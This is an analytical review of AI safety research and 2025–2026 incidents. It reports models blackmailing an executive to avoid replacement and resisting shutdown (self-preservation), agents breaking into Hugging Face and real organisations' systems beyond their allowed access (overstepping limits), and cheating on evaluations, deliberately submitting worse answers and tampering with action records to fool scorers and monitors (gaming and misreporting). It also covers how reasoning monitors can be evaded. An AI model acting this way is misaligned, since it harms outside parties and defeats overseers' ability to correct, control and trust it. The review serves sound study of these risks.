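Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested 16 models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, a model handled email for a fictional company and was instructed to promote American competitiveness. It read in the emails that the company was giving up this aim, that an executive would replace it with another model that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair.

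The researchers ran the scenario 100 times for each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over the company's aims, no model blackmailed anyone, as reasoning from the model's viewpoint predicts.

Some models resorted to blackmail even when the emails said that the replacement would pursue the same goal. By Bostrom's argument, a software agent has little reason to do this, because its successor would carry on the work. The blackmail rates don't show what the motive was. The models may have valued survival for its own sake, not thought the matter through, or continued the story the way stories about threatened AIs usually go.

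In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It tried blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. If recognising a test makes a model behave better, an obviously artificial scenario could understate the problem.

Critics objected that the scenario was contrived, with one guilty secret, one deadline and few other ways out. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged this and knew of no such behaviour in real use. The objection matters a great deal for forecasting, because few office assistants will ever face this situation. Even so, one clear case is enough to show that training hasn't ruled out blackmail.

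Anthropic's summary of the study, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), compares such a model to a trusted employee who turns against the company. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) points out that tests built on this idea mostly check whether an agent will harm its company, and seldom whether it will obey a company that breaks the law. It tested the second case and found agents that covered up fraud and violent crime for their employers. An analyst who looks only for agents that turn against their company would miss that kind of failure.

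### Would a model let someone switch it off?

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems.

In an early round of tests in 2025, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it resisted in 7. The full study covered 13 models and more than 100,000 runs, and the resistance rate reached 97% in some conditions.

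But the models had been given conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to let the script run. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tested whether this conflict explained the resistance by telling the models plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini then stopped resisting.

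The original result may still have something to do with instrumental convergence, since a system that stays on only to finish its maths is doing roughly what the theory describes. But the results with clarified instructions show that these models wouldn't pursue that goal against a clear order. They seem to have guessed badly at what the user wanted most.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates three claims that people often conflate: some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, some future ones will too, and some future ones will do so when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The maths experiment supports the first claim. Supporting the third would require showing that resistance persists despite clear instructions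 and much higher stakes, and the results from the clarified version of the test suggest otherwise.

### The comparison with talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe made the signs for "water" and "bird" after seeing a swan. Enthusiasts thought she had invented a name for it, but she might just have noticed some water and a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that much of the signing copied what the teachers had just signed.

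"Lessons from a Chimp" argues that research on AI scheming has the same three weaknesses as 1970s research on ape language. It says that AI researchers attributed human traits to the systems too readily, relied too heavily on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what would count as scheming. The paper recommends proper control conditions and more careful language.

The comparison is a strong criticism of transcripts chosen for being alarming. It is a weaker criticism of the blackmail study's main result, which was reported with rates and a control condition. It still applies to the inference from "the model blackmailed the executive" to "the model wanted to survive", because the second statement is an interpretation, like the claim about Washoe's swan. The shutdown experiment shows how much a better control can change an interpretation without changing the original data.

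What these experiments couldn't provide was a case in which nobody had arranged the temptation.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Over several days, many of them worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

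OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share an unsanctioned message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each agent had to break into a particular program through one specified weakness. The test's makers estimated that this was impossible in 30% to 40% of the tasks. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and soon knew how to produce the expected answers without doing the work. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would check how they got their answers. They then spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

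The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI was using a scorer that read their records. They could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had, so attacking Hugging Face served no purpose. An analyst who reasoned carefully from the agents' goal and real situation wouldn't have predicted the attack without also knowing about this false belief.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining in the attack's busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as having a broader interest in infrastructure or login details that the agents could share, and 21 as wanting to help the other agents. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

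As for the two predictions, the agents certainly worked round their obstacles, and this time the instructions weren't ambiguous. The instructions named the one permitted method and included a warning that any other would fail. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents also gathered resources, as instrumental convergence predicts. But they wanted these mostly to pass a test, and the investigators found no sign of a plan for what to do afterwards. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task or end their run, because the results might help the others. This behaviour fits the theory worst. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to give it up, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

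These agents' goal may have been the success of the whole group, even if that meant losing one member. That would fit the theory, but nobody had predicted such a goal. Wijk and colleagues mention that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which could explain it, though the agreed scope of the investigation didn't include how the behaviour arose.

The agents also treated human oversight somewhat differently from the AIs in takeover stories. At least 20% of those in the dataset showed clear interest in tampering with records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and they very rarely discussed hiding from people. The investigators also found only three to six transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so.

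A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering. But more than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined it.

That percentage sounds like overwhelming evidence about what these models do, but the agents weren't independent. Hundreds of copies of one model read the same messages, saw that others were already attacking, and followed. It is closer to one event than to 700, and a slightly different first day might have led nowhere. Many such agents will work in parallel in future, however, so their tendency to follow one another is an important finding in its own right. (Anthropic's models also entered real companies' systems during tests that year, without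 a crowd to follow.)

### Acting to please the grader

Yudkowsky and Bostrom mostly wrote about an AI with a goal in the outside world, such as making paperclips. The July agents cared a great deal about a score, which is closer to what Hay observed about AIXI and its reward channel. The evidence that training can teach reward seeking comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

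Reward seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Telling a model what the grader favours doesn't measure this well either. In some transcripts, the model's reasoning identified the setup as a test, and the model chose the user's preference on the grounds that graders would reward it.

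Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed by training two copies of a model on different artificial documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model ignores its grader, the first copy should break the promise no more often than the second.

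The researchers did this with versions of o3 saved at different points in a capability training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was much more responsive to what it thought the grader wanted. It could be very honest, but only when honesty was rewarded. The same trend appeared in 14 coding tests that offered a choice between trivial matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, models increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers. Their choices between two parties who weren't grading changed comparatively little.

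In a separate experiment, researchers compared an ordinary open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that had learned to cheat on tests. The ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86.

These results come from before o3's safety training, so they don't show how the model behaved once OpenAI had finished training it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find it. The replication was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that any amount of reward training will produce a reward seeker.

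The study also doesn't establish why a model seeks approval, which is the question that matters most for the second prediction. A model might want approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to avoid modification and protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward seeking to include both. The first kind of model might be content with high scores, while the second would match the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

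### How training can spread a trait

A habit can spread during training even if nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment with a simple artificial learner that was rewarded only for the quality of its actions. Some actions had a trait that didn't affect the reward. The trait became more common when it happened to accompany good quality and rarer when it accompanied poor quality. It didn't spread if none of the learner's actions had it at the start.

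The researchers describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. In its simplest form, it gives the change in the average level of a trait over one round:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is 1 for an attempt that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, *w* is how strongly training reinforces the attempt, and the bars mark averages. The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait tend to score better.

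Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of attempts. Those attempts score 0.7 on average, the others score 0.5, and training reinforces attempts in proportion to their scores. After one round, the share of attempts in which the model thinks about its grader rises to about 26%. If the scores stayed the same, it would reach about 88% after ten rounds. Real training is more complicated, but the example shows how a modest scoring advantage can turn an occasional habit into the usual one.

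Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, offers a framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A trick might raise the score by 0.3 in one kind of task and do nothing in the others, while working out what the grader wants might raise it by 0.05 in every kind. If there are two equally common kinds of task, the trick raises the average score by 0.15, three times as much as working out what the grader wants. If there are twenty, the trick raises the average by only 0.015, so working out what the grader wants is the better strategy.

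A model that sincerely tries to do what the developers want would also do well across all twenty, so variety alone needn't produce a reward seeker. The two differ on tasks where the grader makes mistakes, because only the reward seeker gains from them. Training on a wider range of examples, the usual remedy for a bad habit, is therefore less dependable here. It could work if developers also make the graders more accurate.

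The early arguments about an AI's motives were mostly based on what would be useful to it. This research is based instead on what training reinforces, which is a better starting point when developers know how the AI was trained but not what its goal is.

### How often models cheat

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of 475 runs of AISI's cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may not have understood that they were breaking a rule, so the objection about unclear instructions may apply here too.

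Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested that objection by giving 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions. Models cheated in 33.0% of runs with the ordinary instructions and in 8.5% with the strictest ones, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain about three-quarters of the cheating in this study, though some of the drop may come from the warning.

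The remaining cheating is harder to excuse, because eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated *more* when told not to. As the rules tightened, cheating shifted from looking up answers online towards targeting the test system itself, which broadly fits the "nearest unblocked strategy" pattern.

Cheating also makes models look more capable than they are. With the ordinary instructions, they passed 41.5% of tasks but honestly solved only 26.1%.

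In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

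Further results appear in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
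| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models in the world are at the top of this table, among the models that use loopholes least, so the ability to find loopholes is not enough to make a model use them. Every model here can plan and carry out a long task, yet their rates differ by a factor of nearly 80. Training, instructions and the developer's priorities must account for much of this difference.

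A low rate could also mean that a model solves more tasks honestly and so has less reason to cheat, or that it recognises tests more often. OpenAI's record is a reason for caution, because its model had the lowest rate in December but the company had lost control of hundreds of agents in July. The July agents ran on different models and had many impossible tasks and very large budgets. A rate from ordinary tasks may be a poor guide to what happens when an agent gets stuck for days.

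### Do capable models make coherent mistakes?

Viewpoint reasoning expects a misaligned system's failures to point in one direction, because they all serve its goal. If failures are scattered at random, imagining a goal behind them won't help much. Hägele and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by giving models the same task repeatedly and dividing their errors into two parts:

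error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "incoherence".

Suppose the right number of servers is 100, and compare three agents. Only the first, which chooses 120 every time, behaves as though it wanted more servers. Its squared error is 400, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0%. The second chooses 80 half the time and 120 the other half. Its squared error is also 400, but all of it from variance, so its incoherence is 100%. The third alternates between 105 and 135. It has a bias of 20, which is 400 when squared, and a variance of 225, so its incoherence is 225/625, or 36%.

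Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more incoherent the longer they spent reasoning and acting. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent, and in several settings they were less coherent. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This is a good reason not to assume that every strange action is part of a plan. But the measured variance depends on what counts as an answer. If the cloud computing agent avoided review by a different route each time, we would measure high variance in its methods but almost none in whether the reviewer saw the plan. Random errors also often cancel out or set off alarms, while a small, consistent bias can add up unnoticed over time.

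The July incident contained both kinds of failure. The agents spread false theories about how the system worked, accidentally impersonated one another, and broke their own runs. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when none answered. But hundreds of agents also kept returning to the same aim for days, and this persistence did the damage. An observer who watched that one agent for an hour might have seen only disorder.

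### Reading a model's reasoning

Ajeya Cotra had to invent the model's thoughts when she wrote about Alex in 2022. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and in August 2026 Cotra and the other investigators could read this raw text in about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI. The agents had written that they wanted to know about the scorer, so the investigators no longer had to infer this from the attack alone.

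Being able to read a model's reasoning greatly changes how people can do viewpoint reasoning. The couples in Eyal and colleagues' experiment predicted their partners' opinions much better after asking them than after imagining their viewpoint. Reading a model's reasoning is in some ways better than asking, since the model usually isn't addressing the reader. It can also reveal motives nobody would have thought of. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model that had gained unauthorised access to the right answers deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

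A model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, models learned to exploit planted flaws in their training tasks on more than 99% of questions. In five of the six training environments, they mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

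METR argued in August 2025 that this finding was less damaging than it sounded. A model can follow a simple hint without thinking about it in words. When METR made the hints so complicated that models had to work through them, the models almost always did so in writing. A plan to deceive an auditor for a week should be more like the complicated hint. Written reasoning is therefore probably much better at revealing elaborate schemes than small biases, such as the imaginary research assistant's slight preference for good news, which it might never mention.

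Højmark and colleagues found a similar gap. In tests designed to bring out reasoning about graders, the two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about them in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. At least 7% of the transcripts must therefore contain such an action without explicit reasoning about the grader. This is why the researchers changed the models' beliefs about the grader and measured whether their behaviour changed, which can show that a belief matters even when the model doesn't write about it.

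Written reasoning also stops being useful if developers train a model to hide its misbehaviour. Baker and colleagues (2025) found in OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to keep cheating and stop writing about it. The July agents seem not to have learned to hide their reasoning in this way. They worked hard to alter the records of their actions but showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read both.

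METR's list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* suggests how useful these records can be. It includes 25 incidents that combined overreach with deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. The July agents went a little further and altered some of their records, but every alteration the investigators found was small and obvious.

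Someone still has to read the records to find such things, and many of the July transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 on computing for AI agents to read the material. These agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The reading agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

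## What does analysis from the human side add?

A model's written reasoning may reveal why it attacked a system, but not why people had left that system within its reach. Human-centred analysis can address that second question because it starts with the people involved.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers have traditionally looked for possible accidents by asking which part might fail and how often. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents that this approach misses because every part works. In Washington state, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move this way, so the rental cars on board were all disabled, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived.

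The Mars Polar Lander was a more expensive example. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The legs also produced false signals when they unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements, and the engines shut down while the lander was still 40 metres up.

Leveson and Thomas therefore treat safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on some process and gets feedback about it. It uses this feedback to form a picture of the current situation, which may be wrong. Thomas (2024) attributes the lander's crash to a wrong picture. The software shut down the engines, which is the right thing to do on the ground, because its picture showed the lander on the ground when the lander was still in the air.

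### The four steps of STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems before they happen. The company with the cloud computing agent could apply it to its spending rule.

The analysts begin with losses, which are outcomes the people involved would find unacceptable, such as customers losing a service. They then look for hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The company can't prevent every failure of a main server, but it can control whether a standby is running, so the hazard is that a service customers need has no standby.

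Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who can act on what and who finds out what happened. Managers set the agent's savings target, the agent changes the servers, and the reviewer approves or refuses large changes. The diagram would show that nobody gets feedback about the total effect of small changes. So the analysts can use STPA to find the gap in the rule without assuming that the agent has any reason to exploit it.

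The analysts then ask, for each action, when it would be unsafe to take it, leave it out, take it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or too short a time. They find that the agent also needs approval to restart the standby servers, because doing so costs $60,000 a month. If the main servers fail at three in the morning, customers have to wait until the reviewer wakes up. An analyst who imagined being the agent would probably miss this problem, because the agent gains nothing from the delay.

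Finally, they ask what could cause each unsafe action. A reviewer with two hundred requests in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. The reviewer may also see the saving but not which customers depend on the servers. Each cause suggests a fix. For example, the company could let whoever is on duty undo a shutdown without approval.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was less optimistic about finding such problems in advance. In 1984 he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and are tightly coupled, meaning one event leads to the next before anyone can step in. Safety equipment can make this worse by adding interactions. Leveson and Thomas give an example from 2013, when two aircraft batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke, but the malfunction also cut power to its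 valves.

Perrow's conclusion may be too strong, since some aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres have avoided disaster for long periods under these conditions. But his account fits AI agents well, because they can take many actions before a person has read about the first one.

### An AI company as a control system

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose engineers use a coding agent. They based the company's safeguards on what real developers have published.

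One of the eight hazards Carlucci and colleagues identify is that the safeguards don't match the abilities of the model in use. An unsafe action that could follow is stopping the agent only after it has done damage. The safety team might recognise the problem at once but have to wait for a decision, or the warning might sit in a queue. The researchers question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast agents act.

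Analysis from the human side also shows that the published frameworks name someone who can extend a model's deployment before an audit, but nobody who can reduce it. When a company switches to a new model, its monitors may still be calibrated for the old one.

These findings are about documents, and a company may have someone with the missing authority without having said so, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. They don't estimate how likely any of the hazards are, because that would require operating data that only developers have.

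An AI system can appear twice in such a diagram, as something people control and as a controller itself. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use this to list ways of losing control, including some in which every component behaves as intended. They don't try to address alignment, and a series of accidents in 2026 showed that this leaves out a lot.

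### The tests that reached the internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model was told to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. It was also told it had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other.

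Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), was largely an analysis from the human side. Nobody had checked every connection beforehand or watched the logs during the runs. The instructions didn't limit where the model could look, and one fictional company shared its name with a real website. Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this view Claude, like the Mars lander, did what would have been right if its picture of the situation had been correct.

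By September Anthropic had changed its mind and regretted relying so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated.

Researchers later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from that run on its own. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, whereas the original had clearly said so about only 1%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the copies had to answer the question and the original did not have to. But the original still described 72% of the evidence as part of the simulation.

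The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. When they added stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Unlike the Mars lander, which a correct reading would have saved, this model often carried on after admitting that it might be attacking something real. It dropped the original route only when a message stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

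Anthropic concluded that people had misconfigured the tests and that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to avoid oversight.

Human decisions had also helped to shape the model. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on impossible tasks, rewarding it for accepting failure. Employees found a version without this training more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers the decision a mistake. Analysts tracing the causes of the attack should therefore include the release decision in their diagram.

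### What each method would have listed

The next table is a reconstruction, made with hindsight, of what a competent analyst could have written before the tests. Some analysts would have found more.

| Hazard | Method that would have listed it |
|---|---|
| A test that should be sealed has an internet connection | Human-centred analysis |
| Nobody watches the run, so nobody can stop it in time | Human-centred analysis |
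| The model attacks outside systems if that might help it finish | Viewpoint reasoning |
| The model tries similar actions after a safeguard blocks one | Viewpoint reasoning |
| The false statement about internet access gives the model an excuse to treat real systems as simulated | Both together |
| The target shuts down on schedule, and a model with no way to end the task looks for another | Both together |
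| The model's mistaken explanation convinces the monitor that reads it | Both together |

A scheduled shutdown in one test shows why safety analysis should combine the human side with the model's viewpoint. The target machine switched itself off after 24 hours, which looks like routine cleanup to an engineer. Someone imagining the model's position would see the danger, but only if they knew about the timer. When the target disappeared, the model went looking for it and ended up attacking unrelated organisations. Researchers later replayed this run with an added instruction that let the model end a broken task without penalty, and it gave up every time within four turns of finding that the target was gone.

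The monitor's mistake also depended on both the model's reasoning and the developer's choice to show it to the monitor. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A developer who knows only that written reasoning is useful evidence would naturally give the monitor as much of it as possible.

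Some of the repairs are simple. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open, but the statement would then be false and mislead the model. Anthropic also asks testers to check that a task is possible before they set it.

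### Harm without an opposed system

Many harms occur without an AI system working against anyone. In misuse, the bad intention comes from a person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and attempts to influence opinion. Analysts can still reason from the viewpoint of an opponent, in this case the customer, but they also need to know how the company checks its customers and how quickly it warns others.

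Some AI failures are honest errors that involve no adversary. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) discusses a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This made the tool look accurate in testing, but it was little use for warning doctors about cases they hadn't yet noticed. An analyst would find this fault by asking what information doctors have, and when, not by reasoning about the tool's goals.

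People can also come to rely on a system too much. Carlucci and colleagues note that a coding agent's explanation reaches the human reviewer together with its code, so even a careful reviewer may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. They also describe how safeguards can weaken together as staff grant exceptions, switch off alarms that never seem to find anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Suppose a developer, a reviewer and a monitor each miss 10% of serious faults, independently of one another. One fault in a thousand then gets past all three. If each gradually comes to miss 30%, 27 in a thousand get past, even though no single change looked alarming.

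The largest harm of this kind is a gradual loss of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this loss could become an existential catastrophe even without a sudden leap in AI ability or an openly hostile AI. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. A government funded by taxes on wages, for example, has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens, and people may find it harder to defend their interests by striking, spending or voting.

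*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single defining event, so there may be nobody to blame for it. An analyst looking for a scheming AI could examine every system in the economy, correctly report that none was scheming, and still miss this risk. It would be more useful to take the viewpoint of a manager whose competitors have all replaced their staff with AI, and who might prefer to keep people on but would go out of business by doing so.

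*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a weakness, because people who noticed that they were losing influence might interrupt that progress while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues think prevention is possible but would take international coordination and extensive regulation, so their argument is better as a warning about incentives than as a forecast.

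### A component that searches

A purely human-centred analysis has the opposite blind spot. One method that Carlucci and colleagues used assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. They acknowledge that this assumption would be wrong for an agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to avoid monitoring.

The assumption matters even when the agent isn't hostile. Suppose a safeguard has a hole that one action in 10,000 would find by chance. Over 1,900 actions, about as many as Mythos 5 took in its run, the chance of finding it is 17%. An agent that wants to get past the safeguard can skip actions that obviously won't help. If that rules out nine actions in ten, each remaining action has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the hole, and the chance over 1,900 actions rises to 85%.

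Past accidents are also less useful for predicting what such an agent will do. If careless engineers keep causing accidents through the same gap in the safeguards, closing that gap will probably make the company safer. But an agent with a target to meet may switch to the nearest unblocked strategy, so accidents from before the fix are weak evidence of what will happen after it.

Anthropic's July diagnosis could easily have led to this mistake. If the company had stopped there, it would have sealed its test networks and left the model's behaviour alone. That would have prevented these attacks, but the same model could have acted just as recklessly wherever it had legitimate internet access. Better training alone isn't enough either, because in a later simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic's newer models still took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos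 5.

### Misuse and misalignment as one category

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks that separating human causes from AI causes is often a mistake. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he argues that misuse will increasingly mean telling an AI agent to do something harmful on its own. After that, events may look much the same as if the agent had chosen the goal itself.

Many of the defences are the same too. Developers need to monitor behaviour in both cases, and finding a model that will later turn against its makers is similar to finding one that somebody has secretly trained to misbehave on a signal. Ngo thinks it matters more to governments who is involved. Terrorists and a national army might both use AI to develop biological weapons, but restricting access to models would do much less to stop the army, because the army would have its own.

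Ngo proposes the concept of a "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately. Outsiders may not know whether the people or the AIs are in charge, and often won't need to know.

Ngo's proposal works well for detecting and containing an attack already under way. It works less well for prevention, which is why Google DeepMind sorts risks by cause. A company can close a criminal's account, but it has to retrain a model that has learned the wrong goal. The category also doesn't cover the sepsis tool, the gradual loss of influence, or Anthropic's tests, because nobody in those cases was trying to seize power. The proposal is most useful as a reminder to check whether defences against misuse also help against misalignment, and vice versa.

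### Whose choices set the pace

A broader disagreement is about whether people's choices or AI's choices will matter more. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly but to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. For example, they argue that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years, so the next question is how to make trials faster and more efficient. They want society to rely less on alignment alone and more on resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence.

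Kapoor and colleagues call the opposing view technological determinism. Its supporters expect superintelligence to overcome such bottlenecks, and Kapoor and colleagues complain that they often ignore the organisations in its way. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, argues that superintelligent AI may bring tremendous changes. The best argument for this comes from reasoning from the AI's viewpoint. A system much more capable than people would see a regulator or a slow committee as an obstacle and look for a way round it.

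That argument works better for some bottlenecks than for others. An AI that doesn't care about permission might get round the officials who oversee a drug trial, but it would still have to wait for the patients' bodies to respond.

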